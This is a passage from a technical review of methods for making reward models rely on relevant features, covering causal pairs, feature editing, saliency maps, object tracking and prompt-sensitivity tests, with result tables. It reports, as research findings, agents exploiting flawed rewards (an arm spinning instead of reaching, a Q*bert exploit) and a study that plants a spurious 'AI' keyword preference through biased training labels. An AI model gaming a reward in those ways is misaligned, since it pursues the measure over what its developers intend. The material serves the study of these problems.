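Each part contributes to the reward, $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$. The training loss requires $r_\parallel$ to explain the preference on its own. In the stricter version of the method, it also penalises any difference in $r_\perp$ between the two clips, A and B:

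$$L_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2 .$$

A looser version only encourages the difference in $r_\parallel$ to be larger than the difference in $r_\perp$. Both versions also limit how much of the reward can come from the reason, so that the other part doesn't disappear.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, the reason points along the first, and the task vector is (0.8, 0.6). A robot picks up a large red cube in clip A, whose vector is (1, 1), and a small blue cube in clip B, whose vector is (0.4, 0). The part of the task vector along the reason gives rewards of 0.8 for A and 0.32 for B, which correctly favour A. The other part gives 0.6 for A and 0 for B, and the penalty of 0.36 pushes this difference towards zero. If the second dimension represents colour, training removes colour from the reward.

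The encoder could also learn to put colour on the first dimension. If every large cube in training is red, "red" fits the reason as well as "large" does. Variation between tasks prevents this. In the tests, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured ranking accuracy. The table gives the results for picking up the larger cube, with either numerical descriptions of the scene or images as input.

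| Training | Numbers, 2 tasks | Numbers, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 60.0% | 70.7% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 62.0% | 70.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 77.3% | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63.3% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 96.0% |

When trained on two tasks with images, the ordinary reward model was wrong in five cases out of six, so it was mostly choosing by colour. The strict version of ReCouPLe did best or joint best in every comparison. Training on four tasks instead of two improved every method with images, including the one that doesn't use reasons, which suggests that variety between tasks explains much of the benefit. The looser version of ReCouPLe does better when preferences have many different reasons. In a test with misleading background colours and four or five reasons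 per task, it reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version.

People would not have to explain every choice, because the strict version still reached 78.3% on the colour-swapped picking task when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But a program wrote all the reasons, and all the tasks were simulated. Real people may give vague or mistaken reasons, or leave out part of what influenced them.

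### Editing a reward model after training

Developers can also try to remove a bias from a finished reward model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version, and switched off the top ten. When they instead subtracted the average difference in raw activations, accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, because raw activations mix formatting with content. Most of the features related to formatting were in the network's early layers.

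Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons in a reward model. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features of a response: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. Whenever the model scores a response, they replace these neurons' activations with their median values. The edit affects fewer than 2% of all neurons.

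### Gains where a bias misleads, losses where it helps

Removing a bias usually raises accuracy on Hard pairs and lowers it on Easy ones. The table shows RM-Bench results for two reward models, FsfairX, which Shinoda and colleagues tested, and Tulu, which Sun and colleagues tested. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character, while the length regression estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend.

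| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neuron editing | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Tulu, none | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Tulu, SteerRM | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |
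| Tulu, SteerRM with another model's features | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.0% |

Some loss of accuracy on Easy pairs is appropriate. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three kinds of pair, so a biased model's high score on Easy pairs comes partly from its style bias. Accuracy on Normal pairs better shows whether a correction has damaged the model's judgement of content. SteerRM does well by this standard when it finds the features in the model it is correcting. On average across six Llama models, it raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points, and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by only 1.0. Using features from another model lowered Tulu's Normal accuracy by more than ten points.

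The length regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones because it had gone from favouring elaborate responses to disfavouring them. Average accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal this reversal. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their neuron editing avoids the trade-off, but it also left most of the bias in FsfairX. It worked slightly better on another reward model, where Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and Easy accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

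RM-Bench has equal numbers of Easy and Hard pairs, but in ordinary use the better answer is often also longer. On RewardBench, the length regression lowered FsfairX's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the preferred response was longer, and raised it from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs where it was shorter. At those rates, the correction improves overall accuracy if the better response is shorter in at least about 17% of pairs.

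### When the labels reward the wrong feature

Most of these methods assume that the training data contain enough evidence to distinguish a spurious feature from a real one. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a dataset with almost no such evidence. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

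A reward model can learn a spurious preference from correct labels. When two answers had similar content and only one mentioned AI, the labeller, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But in the training data, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.21% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave a similar pattern. When Hahm and colleagues tested a standard reward model trained on these labels, it gave the higher reward to the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of matched pairs, contrary to the labeller's own preference.

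The Bradley-Terry loss increases the weight on any feature that the preferred answer has more of, and here about 340 pairs raise the keyword's weight for every one that lowers it. Pairs in which both answers or neither mention AI can help the reward model learn to recognise quality, but they don't lower the keyword's weight.

Hahm and colleagues report that existing methods, including InfoRM, WARM and RRM, do not solve the problem without making responses worse.

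- **WARM** averages the weights of several reward models. This can cancel errors that differ between them, but if they all train on the same labels, they all learn to reward the keyword.
- **InfoRM** keeps the information that best predicts the labels, and the keyword predicts them very well.
- **RRM** adds comparisons with off-topic responses. A network can handle those correctly and still reward the keyword in relevant answers.

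CausalRM passed a similar test. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data, where the phrase was therefore unrelated to quality. Compared with clean training and test data, accuracy on test pairs from the same source fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. However, their training data contained more counterexamples than the earlier test's. If they chose the responses independently, the phrase appeared only in the preferred response in about 16 pairs for every one where it appeared only in the rejected response.

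Even at this ratio, the best predictor of the training labels would use the phrase. When only one response contains it, the odds that this response is preferred are multiplied by 16, which corresponds to adding $\log 16$, or about 2.8, to its reward. CausalRM must therefore have avoided learning part of the pattern in the labels, even though nothing in its loss distinguishes the phrase from quality. The two KL terms, which limit information, may have helped, since accuracy fell to 46.0% without them. But the test used only one fixed phrase, so it is weak evidence that CausalRM would ignore other features that nobody had identified.

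Crome and ReCouPLe require information about the important features instead of a list of the misleading ones. In the keyword dataset, Crome could improve a poor answer without adding "AI", which would teach the reward model that quality matters even without the keyword. There is some evidence that this helps with unlisted biases. Srivastava and colleagues found that Crome, with Gemini writing the edits, did better than the comparison methods on 21 of 23 kinds of edited input, although its training had not targeted any of them. But Crome depends on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. If that model confuses confidence with accuracy, it may make an answer more confident when asked to make it more accurate, and the resulting causal pair will teach the reward model the same mistake.

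## Focus on important regions in images

Crome and ReCouPLe rely on people or language models to describe what matters. In an image, what matters also has a location, so researchers can check whether a reward model uses that part of the image. A reward model is focused if its reward changes a lot when the important regions change and hardly at all when the rest of the image changes.

### Three ways to measure focus

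*Gradient saliency* is the derivative of the reward $R$ with respect to each input number $x_i$, such as the brightness of one pixel:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

The gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels takes little computation and gives a heat map of the whole image, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a reward model gives 1 when the brake light's brightness is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the light is fully on, dimming it slightly doesn't change the reward, so the gradient is zero even though the reward depends entirely on the light.

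An *occlusion map* uses larger changes, like the blurring test that Greydanus and colleagues applied to game-playing networks. If $\phi_p(I)$ is the image with one patch $p$ blurred or painted over, the map shows the resulting change in reward:

$$S_p = \left|R(I) - R(\phi_p(I))\right| ,$$

If blurring lowers the brake light's brightness from 1 to 0.3, the reward drops from 1 to 0 and the light stands out on the map. However, blurring can't show how adding an object to the image would change the reward. It also produces images unlike any in the training data, so the network's output on them may mean little.

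*Counterfactual inputs* are images that researchers make by hand to test a hypothesis, for example by adding a second goal. Their results are the clearest, but they take more work and someone has to think of the hypothesis first.

Researchers often skip this last step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. In one of the games, Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball at tunnels in the wall. One agent's saliency map did highlight a tunnel, but when they mirrored the brick pattern, the highlight did not move with the tunnel. They studied policies, but the same problem applies to reward models because researchers make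 their saliency maps in the same way.

The harm a misplaced sensitivity does depends partly on how far a policy can change the input, which even an accurate gradient doesn't show. Tien and colleagues therefore looked at both the range and the gradient of each input to explain why the simulated arm spun instead of reaching its target. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of speed and falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the target. If speed can vary by 50 units and distance by only 2, spinning can raise the reward by 5, while reaching the target can raise it by only 2.

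### The goal, the ball and the score

Michaud and colleagues applied all three measures to reward models. They trained each network to predict the true reward for every step of an expert's play, without using preference pairs, so noisy human labels can't have caused the errors they found.

Their first environment was a grid of 11 by 11 pixels with a goal in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 when it covered the goal. The reward model received the frames before and after each move, so it could find the goal in the first frame and check whether the agent covered that spot in the second. But the gradients were large mainly in the second frame, where a covered goal is invisible. The researchers therefore guessed that the network had learned to give a reward of 1 when no goal is visible in the second frame and 0 otherwise. They tested this with frames that never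 occur in the game.

| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, the agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | Large negative number |

The network had roughly learned to subtract reward for visible goals. On ordinary frames this closely matches the true reward, because the only goal disappears exactly when the agent covers it.

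Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in a new environment with goals in both corners. Although the reward model's outputs were now wrong, the policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. This is probably because the learned reward still ranked the outcomes correctly. It gave about 0 when the agent covered a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. The researchers say the same reward would fail badly if touching some object removed every goal from the grid, because the policy would learn to touch that object and never reach a goal.

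They also trained reward models on two Atari games, using the four latest frames as input. In Breakout, the occlusion maps usually highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the maps most consistently highlighted the score display.

Both games show a score on the screen, but they update it at different times. In Seaquest the digits change in the same frame as the reward, so the network can detect a reward by comparing the latest frames, without reading the digits. In Breakout the digits change one step after the reward, so the network needs another clue, such as a ball close to the bricks and moving towards them. The two networks had the same kind of architecture and training, so the better focus in Breakout came from the delay in updating the score.

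The reward models were all trained with the score display visible. Removing it left the Breakout model's predictions unchanged and made the Seaquest model's much noisier, as expected from the maps. The effect on policies was less predictable. The table shows the true score that policies reached after training on each reward.

| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
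|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

When the display was removed, the score of the policy trained on the learned reward fell by 37% in Breakout and 24% in Seaquest. The reward model was better focused in Breakout, where it attended to the ball, so these results give no sign that better focus helped the reward generalise. The comparison is weak, because each figure is a single value without error bars and removing the display also hurt the policies trained on the true reward.

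Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in reward as equally important. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the reward model's outputs but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but can change what the policy does. The researchers suggest building new methods on measures such as EPIC, which ignore changes that can't affect the best policy.

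### Sensible heat maps and poor rewards

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained reward models for Atari games in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each game, their method, T-REX, started from 12 recordings of mostly poor play, ranked from worst to best, and used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of excerpts. The researchers covered the score and the number of lives. They then made occlusion maps for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward, and checked whether the reward model could also rank play that was much better than in the recordings.

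| Game | Regions that affected the reward most | Accurate on better play? | Best recording | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks, with some effect from ball and paddle | Yes | 32 | 221.3 |
| Space Invaders | Barriers and aliens | Yes | 600 | 1,032.5 |
| Pong | Ball, with some effect from paddles | Less so | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | Main character, walls, explosion | Less so | 13,235 | 0 |
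| Q*bert | Stairs, in no clear pattern | Less so | 800 | 32,345.8 |

The maps for Pong and Hero look sensible, but the Pong reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the policy trained on the Hero reward never scored a point. In Space Invaders, the position of the player's own ship had no visible effect in the highest-scoring frame, yet the reward model accurately identified better play. The high score in Q*bert is weak evidence about the quality of the reward, because the policy had found a repeatable way to score by making an enemy jump off the edge. Two frames per game are a small sample, but these maps would have been poor predictors of which rewards generalised.

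Breakout also shows that the important regions depend on the reward model's task. Michaud and colleagues trained their network to predict when each point would be scored, and the ball is the best clue to that. Brown and colleagues trained theirs to tell better stretches of play from worse ones, a task for which the number of remaining bricks is very informative. Each network focused on something relevant to its task.

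Heat maps of trained networks can't show whether focusing on important regions causes a reward model to generalise, because the training data may produce both the focus and the generalisation. A better test is to change which regions the model focuses on and keep everything else the same.

### Making a reward model ignore the rest

Masked IRL, in which a language model picks out the relevant inputs for a robot arm, comes close to such a test. The loss that Hwang and colleagues use to discourage reactions to the other inputs is

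$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big| .$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for relevant numbers and 0 for the others. Suppose the instruction is to stay away from the laptop. If noise in the person's position moves the reward by 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3. If noise in the laptop's position moves it by 0.8, the loss doesn't change.

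The comparison model had the same architecture, demonstrations and instructions, but no masking loss. It needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to rank movements equally well. Since only the masking loss differed, the change in focus very probably caused the improvement. The better results with perfect masks also support this explanation.

An instruction such as "Stay away" doesn't identify which object to avoid. The language model therefore also received the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, so it could work out which object the person had steered around. This raised the share of kept numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%, compared with 79% for clear instructions. It also made the learned rewards more accurate on preferences not in the training data.

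Muslimani and colleagues' R2N prunes and regrows a reward model's input connections, and needs no mask. It starts with 20% of the possible connections and replaces the weakest fifth after every 100 training steps. When 90% of the inputs in the running cheetah task were noise, the connections shifted towards the 17 of 171 that mattered. R2N still led to significantly better policies than ordinary PEBBLE when the noise rose to 95%. It also did better when the noise imitated the values of real inputs, although this made the task harder for both methods.

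Changing the reward model's connections contributed to these gains. R2N also changes the networks that choose and evaluate actions, but when the researchers applied the technique only to those networks, the cheetah did significantly worse than with the full method.

It is less clear whether the method helped by improving focus. The researchers also tested networks with sparse random connections that stayed fixed throughout training. These networks can't move their connections towards the relevant inputs, yet Muslimani and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed them on only two of the five tasks. Some of the benefit may come from having fewer connections, which leaves less room to fit noise.

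### Tracking objects instead of pixels

Both of those methods take lists of numbers as input. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, which instead starts from camera images and converts them into the positions of a few objects. A person or a detection program marks the important objects once per task, typically the robot's gripper, the object it handles and the target. Software then tracks points on these objects in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the objects, so a new camera angle or a different colour makes little difference. FLORA also keeps a target that never moves, which a motion mask would leave out.

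A language model then writes a short program that converts the tracked points into a measure of progress. An optimiser fits the program's constants to five successful demonstrations. FLORA adds changes in progress to the reward as potential shaping.

Xu and colleagues trained a real robot arm to open a box, reusing the same reward after they moved the box, turned the camera by nearly 45 degrees or substituted a different box. After 30 minutes of training, the policies succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 to 10 for policies trained with ReWiND, a reward model that estimates progress directly from video.

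The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows how closely the learned reward's ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts matched the true ranking on eight simulated tasks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Version of FLORA | Familiar positions | Objects and gripper moved by 40 cm |
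|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Positions not relative to objects | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Neural network instead of program | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Three demonstrations instead of five | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The neural network received the same tracked points as the program, so the background could not affect it, but its rankings were still worse, even in familiar positions. The training objective favours a measure of progress that rises steadily over time, and the network learned to produce one almost perfectly. However, all the demonstrations were successful, so it had no examples of failure to learn from. The program did better because it contained explicit geometric rules, such as how close the gripper should be to a handle. A reward model can therefore produce poor rankings even when its input contains only the relevant objects.

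In Xu and colleagues' results for new positions, the program matters less than other factors, although they call its rigid rules decisive in preventing the reward from memorising its few demonstrations. Replacing the program lowered the ranking score by only 0.05, whereas removing the object-relative positions lowered it by 0.10 and removing two demonstrations lowered it by 0.15. In one task, limiting the demonstrations to an eighth of the usual range of positions reduced the score from 0.92 to 0.17 in new positions but hardly changed it in familiar ones.

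### Testing stability and sensitivity together

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, present a method called DiTaR that doesn't need anyone to mark the objects. It learns to separate task information from other visual information in two stages:

1. A network learns to reconstruct later frames of a video from earlier ones, the written instruction and a small code. Because the instruction already describes the task, the code mostly needs to hold other visual details.
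2. The researchers freeze this network and take the instruction away from the part that reconstructs the frames. A new encoder has to replace it with a second code extracted from the video, which should therefore describe the task.

Another network predicts the second code from the preceding frames and the instruction. If $e_t$ is its prediction error at time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \exp(-e_t) - \exp(-e_{t-4}) ,$$

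so behaviour earns reward when it comes to resemble the expected course of the task more closely. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the reward is $0.82 - 0.61 = 0.21$.

Li and colleagues tested the reward on expert videos by changing the camera angle or lighting, which should not affect it, and separately by scrambling the frames, which should lower it. They compared DiTaR with ReWiND and two other methods, VIPER and Diffusion Reward, that base the reward on how well a video-prediction model predicts the frames. Each entry below is an average over three kinds of alteration. For camera and lighting, it is the absolute change in reward.

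| Reward model | Simulation: scrambled order | Simulation: camera and lighting | Real robot: scrambled order | Real robot: camera and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | −23.4% | 24.0% | −4.8% | 3.4% |
| VIPER | −8.1% | 45.1% | −9.1% | 18.6% |
| ReWiND | −4.8% | 48.2% | +6.6% | 33.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | −0.1% | 42.3% | −0.6% | 29.3% |

DiTaR's reward was by far the most stable under changes of camera and lighting, but in simulation these harmless changes moved it about as much as scrambling the videos did. On real videos, VIPER was more sensitive than DiTaR to scrambling, but its reward also changed much more with the scenery. Scrambled videos are also an easy test of sensitivity, because a policy that fails at a task still produces frames in a natural order.

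DiTaR may be less sensitive to the camera because its training videos were varied, rather than because it separates the two codes. About 95% of those videos showed real robots and came from several large collections with varied camera views, whereas the other methods were trained only on expert videos of the tasks in question.

A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced the task code with one from an ordinary reconstruction network, then retrained the prediction network with the same settings. Across 12 simulated tasks, the resulting policies' success rate fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. It was 56.8% with no learned reward, only the simulator's success signal and an exploration bonus. This is good evidence that the choice of representation matters. But the policies trained in unaltered scenes, so the result doesn't show that the task code helps when the scenery changes.

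### Does focus cause generalisation?

Reducing a reward model's dependence on irrelevant inputs can lead to better judgements or better policies, even when the demonstrations or preferences stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from Masked IRL and from the experiments in which Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the reaching task. In both cases, the researchers knew, or had a good estimate of, which inputs were irrelevant. Those inputs were lists of numbers, whereas with images someone first has to find the important regions, and a mistake at that stage can remove information the reward depends on.

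A reward model can focus on the right regions and still fail to generalise. In the feeding task, a perfect heat map would have highlighted the spoon and the mouth, but it would not have shown the confusion over signed distances that sent the spoon past the person's head. Heat maps are therefore more useful for finding a suspicious dependence, such as the one on Seaquest's score display, than for confirming that a reward model will generalise.

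## Focus on the relevant parts of a prompt

For text, the reward should depend on the parts of the prompt that determine which response is better. In a chat, the prompt includes the whole conversation so far. If a user mentions a nut allergy and three messages later asks for a snack recipe, the allergy should lower the reward for almond biscuits, but a remark about the weather should not affect the reward.

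The Bradley-Terry loss gives a network only a weak incentive to focus on the relevant parts of a prompt. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, and the same two responses seldom appear under another prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network can therefore lower its training loss by scoring responses without using the prompt. The fault shows only when a response that suited one prompt appears under a different one.

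### Deleting most of a conversation

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the prompt a reward model needs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then deleted more and more of each held-out prompt, starting from the beginning.

| Share of prompt deleted | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
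| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

They conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and judged mostly by the response. The last row supports this, because with almost none of the prompt left, the model kept more than half of its 22-point advantage over guessing.

The small drop after deleting the first 90% of the prompt is weaker evidence. Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark which tenths of each long prompt were relevant to judging the responses. Relevant text appeared throughout, but most often near the end, which is the last part removed when deleting from the beginning. The last 10% of a 300-token prompt is 30 tokens, enough for a question such as "Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?" Someone who saw only that question and two answers could often pick the better one, so even a perfect reward model might lose little accuracy. Deleting the next 7%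 lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, nearly twice as much as deleting the first 90%, so the model does use the end of the prompt. Deleting from the end instead, or asking people to judge the same shortened prompts, would show how much of the remaining accuracy is legitimate.

A more direct test changes the prompt so that a different response becomes right. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, a user explains early on that they need a laptop for work and browsing, and the response lists gaming laptops. When the user's last message repeated that the laptops were for office work, the list got a reward of 1.52. When the researchers cut this detail from only the last message, the reward rose to 2.36, although the list was still wrong. The rise is consistent with a model that uses the last message and neglects the earlier ones, but it is weak evidence because Bradley-Terry rewards aren't comparable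 across prompts.

Their test on the RPR dataset avoids this problem by comparing two responses under each prompt. RPR pairs each question with two scenarios that call for opposite preferences. The reward model switched its preference correctly in only 19% of cases. RPR differs from the model's training data, which may explain some of the failures, but the scenario clearly had too little influence on the reward.

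### Deleting a question and replacing it

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong et al., 2025) studied reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so their scores mean the same thing for every question. The study sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how much changes to the input affected their scores. Deleting the question generally had the smallest effect, substituting another question had a larger one, and changing the numbers in the question had the largest, especially on the word problems of GSM8K.

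The reward models were also used to pick the best of several solutions to each question. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork reward models chose from 16 solutions per question written by a Qwen model, and the Llama reward model chose from eight written by a much weaker Llama model.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B |
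|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Wrong question and solution | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% |

Without the question, the reward models still achieved 71% to 93% of the usual gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that the importance of understanding the problem is overstated.

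The other changes suggest instead that a reward model can find many errors without seeing the question, because a solution usually repeats the question's important numbers. If a solution begins "Tom has 5 apples and buys 3", the model can check the addition, but not whether Tom started with five. Deleting the question therefore tests whether its information is available elsewhere, while changing its numbers tests whether the model notices that the question and solution conflict. A large change in reward is correct when the numbers change, because the old solution no longer answers the question.

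The results with the wrong question are also consistent with a model that uses the question. None of the solutions answers the wrong question, so they all deserve a low score and the model has no good basis for choosing among them. The Llama reward model's choices were slightly worse than no selection. These models depend on the question when they have one, although they can often work without it.

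### Similar questions with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test in which the response alone gives no useful information. They searched preference datasets for pairs of prompts with similar wording but different meanings, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The reward model has to match each prompt with the response that people preferred for it.

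If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the two prompts and $r_A$ and $r_B$ their responses, *response consistency* is the share of cases in which

$$R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_A, r_B),$$

and *instruction consistency* is the share in which

$$R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_B, r_A).$$

"Random access memory" and "read-only memory" are each a good answer to one of the two questions. A reward model that ignores the prompt prefers the same answer for both, so it is right for one question and wrong for the other, and its average accuracy is 50%.

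| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models based on LLaMA-7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The figures are averages over question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The same reward models ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so accuracy on ordinary pairs can hide an almost complete failure to tell similar prompts apart. In translation, the models often failed to distinguish an accurate translation from a translation of a different sentence about the same earthquake.

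Response consistency is the fairer measure, because instruction consistency compares rewards across prompts, and Shen and colleagues expected the models to do worse on that. Three of the researchers produced the human figures by judging 100 examples. The reward models were based on an early open language model, so newer reward models may do better.

Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model on examples in this format from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Raters preferred the answers of a chatbot trained with this reward model in 42.2% of comparisons, and those of a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model in 31.1%. The raters found the first chatbot's answers more useful, but about equally relevant and factual. Training the reward model on these examples hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary pairs, so the usual test would not have shown the improvement.

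### Separating the reward for the response alone

Mao and colleagues found that swapping prompts had little effect on a widely used reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They took preference pairs from its training data, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and recalculated the reward difference between the two responses. The differences stayed centred on their original values. By contrast, the mathematics models' choices became nearly useless when they received the wrong question. This may be because those models learned from labels for correctness, which depends closely on the question, whereas general qualities of a response can explain many human preferences.

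To measure this tendency, Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-related part, $r_1$, and a prompt-free part, $r_2$, which is the same whatever the prompt:

$$r(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y).$$

Write $\Delta r$ for the difference in reward between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\Delta r_2$ for its prompt-free part. They choose $\Delta r_2$ so that, once it is subtracted, the remaining preference is neutral on average over the prompts $x$ that could have produced the two responses:

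$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1, y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores "random access memory" 3 points above "read-only memory" for the RAM question and 1 point above it for the ROM question, and that both questions are equally likely. The model gets the ROM question wrong. The prompt-free difference is 2, because $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ average to ½. Subtracting it leaves +1 for the RAM question and −1 for the ROM question, which favours the right answer to each. The model had some information about which answer fits which question, but its general preference for "random access memory" outweighed it on the ROM question.

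A simple average of the differences would also give 2 here, but one extreme value can distort it. If the difference is −1 for nine prompts and +100 for a tenth, the average is 9.1, which favours the first response. The formula gives about −0.78, which favours the second, the response that scores higher for nine of the ten prompts.

Finding the exact value requires knowing how likely each prompt was to produce the two responses. For most datasets nobody can calculate this, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed probability and divide the rest equally among other sampled prompts.

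The method then uses the prompt-free difference to decide which pairs to train on first. If the difference already strongly favours the preferred response, the network can rank the pair correctly without the prompt, and more training on that pair would reinforce its tendency to ignore the prompt. The method therefore leaves such pairs for later.

In one test, the longer response was the preferred one in 80% of training pairs. The method raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. Another test added pairs with reversed labels and an extra instruction, such as a request for the shortest possible response, so that the right choice depended on the prompt. With ordinary training, the added pairs lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%. The method recovered almost all of this loss, reaching 51.6%.

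With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. RRM, the earlier data-augmentation method, reached 77%. Some of the gain may come from training on harder pairs, because a pair with a small prompt-free difference often has a small total difference too.

However, a large prompt-free difference isn't always a bias. An insulting or garbled response is worse than a polite, clear one under almost any prompt, and even length often reflects something readers want. Mao and colleagues' method postpones training on such pairs without penalising the preference, so it probably does less harm than forcing the prompt-free part to zero. They also warn that real rewards may not be a simple sum of the two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

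### Training the attention directly

Dou and colleagues tried to make reward models use the prompt by changing their attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the internal lookup at another token. Their method, AttnRM, splits each long prompt into ten segments and asks a language model which ones matter for judging the responses. It then adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

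$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(Z_w + Z_l) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,(J_w + J_l).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model computes the reward from the final token, and $Z$ is that token's average attention score on the relevant tokens. $J$ is the standard deviation of those scores. Training therefore favours attention that is higher on the relevant tokens and spread evenly across them. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 0.2.

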